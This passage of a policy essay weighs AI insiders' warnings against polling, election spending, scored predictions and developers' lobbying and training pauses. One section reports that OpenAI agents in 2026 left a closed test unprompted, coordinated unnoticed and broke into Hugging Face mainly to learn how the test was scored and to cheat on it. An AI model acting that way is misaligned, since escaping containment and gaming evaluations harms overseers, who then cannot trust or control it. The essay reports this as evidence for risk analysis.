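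However, the experiments leave a large part of the complaint untested. Bristow and colleagues describe the critics as worrying mainly about regulators, academics and funders, who have limited time and money. A voter can worry about two dangers as easily as one, but a committee that spends its available time on superintelligence has none left for biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker exposure than a week in which every channel covers the same resignation.

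Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages raise the most concern about AI, and found that people became more concerned when they read about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot picture themselves in a story about extinction. Their paper is a preprint, and they work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they have a practical interest in learning which messages work, but no obvious reason to prefer this result. Ten months later, an extinction warning attracted more attention than any message about jobs had. That single surge does not refute their claim that such warnings had failed to produce sustained mobilisation.

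Neither study varied who gave the warning or what it had cost them. Research in other fields suggests that both matter.

- Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, found that a criminal persuaded people much better when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones.
- Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) had Americans read about climate researchers with large or small carbon footprints. Readers found the researchers with large footprints less credible and were less inclined to follow their advice on saving energy.
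- Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, studied volunteers who promoted solar panels in Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had bought panels through the scheme themselves recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who had not.

All three results fit the theory of costly signals, but none involves a resignation. Climate researchers and solar volunteers also recommend actions their audience can take themselves, whereas almost nobody who reads a resignation letter has an AI job to quit.

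Coxon's case would make a good experiment because researchers could vary what participants know about his finances without inventing anything. Everyone would read the same extract from his post. A random half would also learn that he left before his Anthropic shares vested, and an independently chosen random half would learn that he kept a stake in OpenAI. Participants would separately rate how sincere he was and how likely his warning was to be right, then say whether they supported a particular bill and rank AI against other issues. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in support from a starting level of 50 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each half, or 3,140 in all, which is less than a third of Hoes and Gilardi's sample.

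If people reason in line with signalling theory, learning about the lost shares should raise their rating of his sincerity substantially and their rating of his accuracy much less. A second experiment could compare messengers. Academics, executives and employees all signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same words to a professor, a chief executive or a staff researcher. Repeating both experiments with legislative staff would test whether the results hold among people who work on policy, and asking all participants again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

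### Wide support and low priority

In the Yahoo News survey, most Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity, but 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A fear can be sincere and widespread without changing people's behaviour, including their voting.

In November, more voters cited corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement as concerns than cited AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit poll as showing that the election was a referendum on Donald Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Democrats who oppose AI data centres win key midterm races across US* (Head Topics) that even data centre regulation was not a top issue for most voters.

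How highly voters prioritise an issue matters a great deal to a lawmaker. Suppose 60 per cent of her voters support an AI safety bill and 30 per cent oppose it, but only one supporter in 30 would change their vote over it, compared with one opponent in six. By backing the bill, she gains the votes of 2 per cent of the electorate and loses those of 5 per cent, even though her voters favour it by two to one. A warning helps her a great deal if it makes existing supporters care more about the bill, but very little if it only persuades more people to support it. The published polls seldom measure whether supporters have come to care more.

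Politicians' behaviour is indirect evidence of what they think voters care about, and in 2026 they moved fastest on data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them. Of the 34 winners of governors' races in the Associated Press report, 32 favoured stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 favoured bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted his state as a centre of AI development but stopped issuing permits that year. He still lost. After the election, Josh Hawley became the most senior Republican to support a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

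A pause on AI development itself has much narrower support among politicians. The Center for AI Safety found that support mainly among newly elected progressives such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan. It also warned that restrictions on data centres would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because companies can build in other states or countries and make models more capable without adding computing power. Lawmakers could therefore satisfy most voters who are angry about AI without addressing the danger Coxon described.

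The results of political spending are hard to interpret. Public First, a group that favours stricter rules and whose funders include Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that many of its candidates held safe seats. In the most direct contest between the two, a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had introduced New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost.

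The groups' caution later in the year may be more informative than their results. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports The Intercept's finding, published days before the election, that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter attributed the retreat to the public's dislike of data centres and of AI itself. The same article says that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, so donors apparently thought AI was unpopular enough for industry backing to hurt a candidate, even if few people would vote on it alone.

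## Whether earlier warnings came true

Some of the deadlines in insiders' warnings about AI have now passed. This section scores only claims with a date or an event that an outsider could check, marking each as borne out, not borne out, or not yet testable. Jan Leike's remark about OpenAI's priorities is not scored because it described the present and made no prediction, and the same is true of most resignation statements.

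The original wording of a warning matters because reports sometimes alter it. Evan Hubinger estimated a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI would kill everyone within "the next decade". The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which moves the end of the period from 2036 to about 2030.

These are well-known predictions, and people remember striking hits and misses best, so the marks do not add up to a success rate.

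### Predictions by insiders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version because it feared "malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Dario Amodei, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever helped write, listed misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam as possible misuses. The company said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision.

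Six months after the warning about GPT-2, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the smaller versions it had released, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It released the full model that November. The warning did not come true for GPT-2, but it did for language models in general. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

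The 2023 pause letter presented its warnings as questions, such as "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" It gave no dates and did not define a flood, so there is no clear way to judge whether the warnings came true. It also did not predict a disaster within the six months of the proposed pause, so the absence of one does not count against it.

William Saunders was more precise. In Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, he told senators it was "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The three years end in September 2027, so the claim cannot be tested yet. If no such system has been built by then, that would count only slightly against him,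 because he said "plausible" and not "likely".

The definition of AGI will matter when the predicted date arrives. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, an easier standard to meet than outperforming people at most paid work.

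### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo has made many more predictions that can be checked. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right, although its writer later worked with him and is a friendly judge. The exceptions it lists include two events that happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

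In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A story with that many details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to score its predictions one at a time.

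AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
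| Length of coding task that AI can complete | Pace of 1 | 1.04, or 0.66 against a published graph that contained an error |

The scenario had superintelligence arriving in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would take about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65) and arrive around May 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved this date to mid-2030.

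The team graded its own predictions, and its choice to average over categories affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent. The prediction about how much AI would speed up research also scored badly. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, a blog that checked the grading, the team said this was mostly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Still, the team published an unflattering figure and admitted that its timelines had lengthened over the year. Most of the 2025 predictions were right about the direction of change but overestimated its pace. The prediction of superintelligence by the end of 2027 cannot be tested yet.

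### Executives and sceptics

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* rates the prediction mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

In July 2023 Amodei warned the Senate that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. That time has now come. No such attack has happened, but he was describing what the models would make possible. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official risk levels for biological weapons, partly as a precaution. Neither those changes nor the absence of an attack can settle whether he was right. Anthropic also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of that at about 6 per cent.

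Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't show understanding, but that would be a different claim from the one he made in 2022.

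Gary Marcus did better in March 2024, when he predicted that the year would bring "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. His prediction that there would be no massive advance is more debatable, because OpenAI announced o1 that September. Saunders told the Senate that the new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to gold-medal standard. Marcus's better-known claim is from a 2022 article, which said that deep learning was "hitting a wall". It had no date, so it is left unscored, as are the fears in the pause letter.

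The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" would happen and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 seem to have already refuted the first prediction, though that depends on what the author counts as "particularly scary". The deadline for the second prediction is still a year away.

| Source | Claim | Date | Mark |
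|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | People will misuse language models to deceive | None, but checkable | Borne out, though not for GPT-2 |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text models will never learn a simple fact about tables | None, but checkable | Not borne out |
| Amodei, 2023 | AI may enable many more biological attackers | July 2026 | Not yet testable |
| Marcus, 2024 | No GPT-5, or a disappointing one | End of 2024 | Borne out |
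| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Not borne out |
| Saunders, 2024 | AGI is plausible | September 2027 | Not yet testable |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Revenue | End of 2025 | Borne out |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Coding score | Mid-2025 | Not borne out |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Not yet testable |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027* | Nothing particularly scary | End of 2027 | Not borne out, on a plain reading |
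| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Things could be out of control | End of 2027 | Not yet testable |

Careful forecasters have also tended to expect too little progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) gave an average chance of 9.7 per cent to a set of AI advances that later happened, and experts in the field gave 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These results are a reason to distrust predictions that progress is about to stall, but they do not show that the warnings about danger are right, because a model can become more capable without causing a catastrophe.

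### What the 2026 break-ins confirm

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left a closed test unprompted and cooperated without OpenAI noticing, as some people had feared AI systems might. Saunders had warned in 2024 that AGI could carry out cyberattacks on its own. The attack was a milder form of what he described, and it came from less advanced systems than he had in mind.

The OpenAI incident did not test the claim that AI will kill everyone or take permanent control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as surviving people losing their influence over where civilisation is going, with no realistic way to get it back. OpenAI contained the agents in July, and outside investigators reconstructed what they had done. Nothing suggests that the agents planned to take power. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý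 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the investigators found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored and to cheat on it.

The incident should still slightly raise a lawmaker's estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control for good. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a break-in was 90 per cent likely if AI is going to escape control and 60 per cent likely if its failures will always be containable. The odds of escape then rise by half, so a lawmaker who had put the chance at 10 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent. To raise it much further, she would need evidence that better distinguishes the two possibilities, such as agents that resist shutdown and keep running for weeks.

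Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, went further that September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The July attack is some evidence that control could be lost, but almost none that the loss would be irreversible. He gave no date, so his warning cannot be scored as right or wrong.

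### Insiders and the wider field

Hubinger's estimate resembles the figures in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts published the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using data from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate for the worst outcomes rose from 5 per cent in the 2023 edition to 10 per cent.

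Unlike Hubinger's estimate, which covers only extinction within a set period, the survey question has no time limit and is broader. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that the 2023 version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The rise in the median also exaggerates how much opinion moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

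AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses to take its survey, and about a tenth replied. Staff of frontier developers were probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the conferences from which the group drew its list. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who answered an earlier edition, later regretted taking part and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Wording does affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 edition, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question.

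Researchers who take the risk seriously do not all want to slow down. In the newest edition of the survey, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34 per cent if it developed more slowly. Far more respondents worried about false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals (46 per cent). Portfolio also cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

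The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions. In May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe within five years that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people by 2030.

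| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's deadline of 2036 falls between the first two dates. So even if progress is rapid, the median expert would probably put the chance by 2036 below 5 per cent. Hubinger gave more than 10 per cent for a much deadlier event. The institute's panel also expects slower progress than the companies do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

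Some insiders are far more pessimistic than Hubinger. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about half, with no time limit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

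Insiders may be more worried than outsiders because they have seen unreleased models, or because worried people tend to take safety jobs. To help separate these explanations, a survey could ask staff throughout the frontier developers, including engineers and salespeople, the same question about what will happen by a specific date.

### False alarms

Research on natural hazards gives mixed support to the common objection that people stop listening to repeated warnings when nothing happens. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher recent rate of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, earlier false alarms had had little influence on whether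 people evacuated.

Tornado warnings expire within the hour, so everyone knows which were false, while most AI warnings never expire. No study appears to have measured whether the warnings about GPT-2, or any other early warnings, reduced trust in insiders. Americans' concern about AI did not fall noticeably between 2023 and 2025 in Pew's polls, although no catastrophe happened in those years. Warnings that don't seem to come true might damage trust more among lawmakers, who hear the same witnesses repeatedly.

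The usual reply is that one quiet year cannot refute a warning about an unlikely event. How good a reply this is depends on the probability and the deadline. A 10 per cent risk over ten years, spread evenly, is a yearly risk h for which

(1 − h)^10 = 0.9, which gives h ≈ 1.05%.

Someone who holds this view gives a quiet year a 98.95 per cent probability, while a sceptic who sees no danger gives it 100 per cent. A quiet year therefore favours the sceptic by only 1.01 to 1, and even a quiet decade by only 1.11 to 1. Three quiet years would count more heavily against Williams's view, favouring the sceptic by 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 to 1, provided that governments and companies had done nothing to slow AI down.

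The same arithmetic is a problem for Hubinger's side. If ten uneventful years would hardly count against a warning, its author cannot gain much credibility by waiting, and if an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Insiders who want lawmakers to trust them need to predict smaller events as well. One example, from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this 62 per cent likely by 2050 and, if it happened at all, as likely as not to happen by 2035. That implies a roughly 31 per cent chance by 2035, high enough for the outcome to count for or against anyone who makes the forecast.

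Giving a probability with a warning may also limit the harm from false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people read a forecast and a recommendation, then decided whether to treat roads against ice. Those who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

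## How rival developers use and answer the warnings

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both say that AI development needs to slow down, and both want common rules so that no competitor can take advantage of their caution. An executive might ask for such rules because he is sincerely afraid or because he hopes to burden his rivals, so a lawmaker learns little from the request itself. She can learn more from the bills each company has supported, the candidates its leaders have funded, and what it has given up without being legally required to.

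### Why a company asks for a rule before it slows down

Suppose, using invented figures, that two equal companies share a market worth 10. If both move at the same speed, each earns 5. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and the other earns 8. Each company that races also creates a danger that both chief executives count as a personal loss of 2.

| | If the other races | If the other slows down |
|---|---|---|
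| Race | 5 − 4 = 1 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Slow down | 2 − 2 = 0 | 5 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) drew in July. Each company's payoff is higher by 1 if it races, whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up with 1. A rule that slowed both would give each 5. An executive can therefore refuse to slow down alone and still lobby for a compulsory slowdown without contradicting himself.

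A warning changes the competition if it changes executives' estimate of the danger. If they put the danger at h instead of 2, slowing down alone is worthwhile when 2 − h is more than 5 − 2h, that is, when h is above 3. Below that, a worried executive asks for a rule and keeps racing. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argued that Amodei's September essay repeated Jacob Coxon's diagnosis point by point but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Amodei may put h lower than Coxon does. But he also thinks that authoritarian states might take the lead if careful developers fell behind, in which case slowing down alone might not reduce the danger.

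Companies could also agree to slow down only when test results warrant it. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. No developer would lose ground by pausing, provided that everyone reported failures honestly.

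Now suppose A's share of the market is worth 7 and B's is worth 3. A new rule slows both companies and requires them to have security staff and testers. A already employs most of the people it would need, so complying costs A 1 and B 4. B would lose money and close, leaving A with the whole market. The table shows how A's chief executive would value each outcome.

| | If he fears the danger | If he does not |
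|---|---|---|
| No rule, and both race | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 |
| A rule that costs each company 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| A rule that costs A 1 and B 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Both executives would ask Congress for the rule that closes B, and both could give the same speech about safety. Only the one who fears the danger would prefer the even-handed rule to no rule. But he also prefers the rule that closes B to the even-handed one, so a sincere executive may still propose an unfair rule to lawmakers.

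### Safety as a competitive advantage

Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), some people in Silicon Valley see him as a safety-minded leader, and others as a "doomer" who wants to shut out the competition.

Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to recruit. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's account of this. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in will exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. He also objects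 that Anthropic encourages a race to superintelligence at the same time.

Anthropic has hired some of OpenAI's critics and best-known researchers, including Jan Leike and John Schulman, who both joined in 2024. Critics give up less by leaving when a competitor will hire them. This makes it easier for more people to speak out, but it also makes each departure weaker evidence of conviction.

Insiders also criticise other companies directly, as Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic did in July 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Barak, who called xAI's approach completely irresponsible, acknowledged that he worked for a competitor. Both men's employers stood to gain from the criticism, but anyone could check whether the report existed, so the critics' motives hardly mattered. xAI published a report in August, though nobody outside the company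 can say whether the criticism hastened it.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found Claude 4 models weaker at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards. A rival has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, so its tests are useful as long as it publishes its methods.

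OpenAI has been harsher with some outside critics. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed non-profits that had criticised it, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that it had sent more subpoenas than people had realised. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. That was a legitimate question, but a legal demand for a small charity's private messages could still discourage future critics.

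Neither company could easily turn Coxon's resignation against the other, because he had worked at both and accused both.

### The capture charge and the reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was more like something grown than made, and that its makers did not fully understand it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused him of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

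The charge is strongest if it does not assume that Clark was lying. Executives can believe everything they say about a danger, because people believe in a danger more easily when the remedy benefits them. A leading developer already employs the lawyers, security engineers and testers that its preferred rules would require, so complying would cost it little but would cost a newcomer a great deal. Few people outside such companies know enough to advise a regulator, so the companies would supply much of its staff and many of its definitions. Frightened legislators are also less likely to ask who benefits from the rules.

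According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained after Amodei's second essay that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down.

One reply is that the rules exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies not working at the frontier. Such an exemption would protect a video startup like Le Pogam's, but not a newcomer with enough money to train a frontier model, which is the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

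The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a different reply in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He says that real capture happens slowly, over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and most of them distrust the industry. His argument is a good defence of Amodei's essays but a poor one of the draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices in private in October 2026.

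Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincerely concerned. He also reported that the commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried, but thinks the company makes the problem look more solvable than it is to justify building AI. On this view, Anthropic's commercial interest leads it to understate the danger, whereas Sacks thinks it leads the company to exaggerate.

### Bills and lobbying

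Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 in 2024 made the bill cheaper for every company it covered, including Anthropic's smaller rivals. A company that wanted rules mainly to keep out competitors would have favoured expensive ones, so the amendments are more consistent with an ordinary dislike of being regulated.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
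| Anthropic | Obtained amendments, then gave mild support | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Signed |
| Google | Opposed it | No endorsement | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed it | No endorsement before the governor signed it | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No known position | Signed only the safety chapter |

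Anthropic has supported more regulation than its competitors, but the bill it endorsed outright required little that the company was not already doing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker safety document to satisfy such laws, and that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses its models internally. Musk's support for SB 1047 is more surprising, because xAI would have had to comply too. But he was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

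Lobbying filings are less revealing because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not what it wanted done to them. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent more than $24 million.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that any federal override of state laws should be "surgical". Anthropic's leaked October draft proposed a broader override. In November, after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic's private position was therefore laxer than its public one, at least for a while, and publicity seems to have narrowed the difference. A year earlier, Transformer had warned AI safety advocates that trading away state laws would make them look too close to the industry.

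### Election spending

OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had $125 million from donors who included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million is about 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November, a small enough share to be consistent with either motive.

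Besides Scott Wiener, Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel, who had written an AI law in Colorado. Leading the Future had helped defeat Alex Bores in New York, but its spending achieved less elsewhere. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose, as NDTV Profit reports.

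*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that candidates did well in the general election by attacking the industry. Leading the Future may get more from blocking bills than from backing candidates. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

NDTV Profit reported that after the Bores race, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly. Few resignations or open letters have had such a measurable effect on what an executive did with money.

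Brockman's donations are also some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI could afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic, so if strict rules were an obvious way to protect a market leader, Brockman, as OpenAI's president, should have donated in support of them too.

### Promises dropped and training paused

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In terms of the two-company example, Anthropic had promised to slow down whatever its rival did, then withdrew the promise when keeping it might have put it at a disadvantage. The reversal is relevant to lawmakers when a company offers a voluntary pledge in place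 of a law.

Other developers have broken promises or kept them late. OpenAI reportedly never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had announced. xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework and published one that August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the report on the model's safety tests. Developers have also kept some promises. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported that the two companies agreed in August 2024 to let the US government institute examine new models before release. The institute tested models from both companies that autumn.

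In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, though no law or agreement required it. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

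OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models. It later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). By late November it was releasing new models again, including Astra 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*).

These pauses show that a developer can slow down alone for a few weeks and survive. They came after failures in the companies' own systems. Employees had been asking for more caution for years, but no frontier developer is known to have stopped a large training run in response.

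Calvin listed nine ways in which Anthropic's conduct contradicted its warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the abandoned pause pledge. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three of them better, including the draft bill, but defended the change to the pledge as necessary flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money.

Some items on that list are better evidence of sincerity than others. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei says the delay probably erased a good part of its lead of several months. It also blocks so many biology questions that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Both decisions helped its rivals. Its support for limits on chip exports to China is more ambiguous evidence, because the limits anger the chip suppliers Anthropic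 depends on but also hold back its Chinese competitors. thezvi thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases, which would make those sacrifices weaker evidence of sincerity.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

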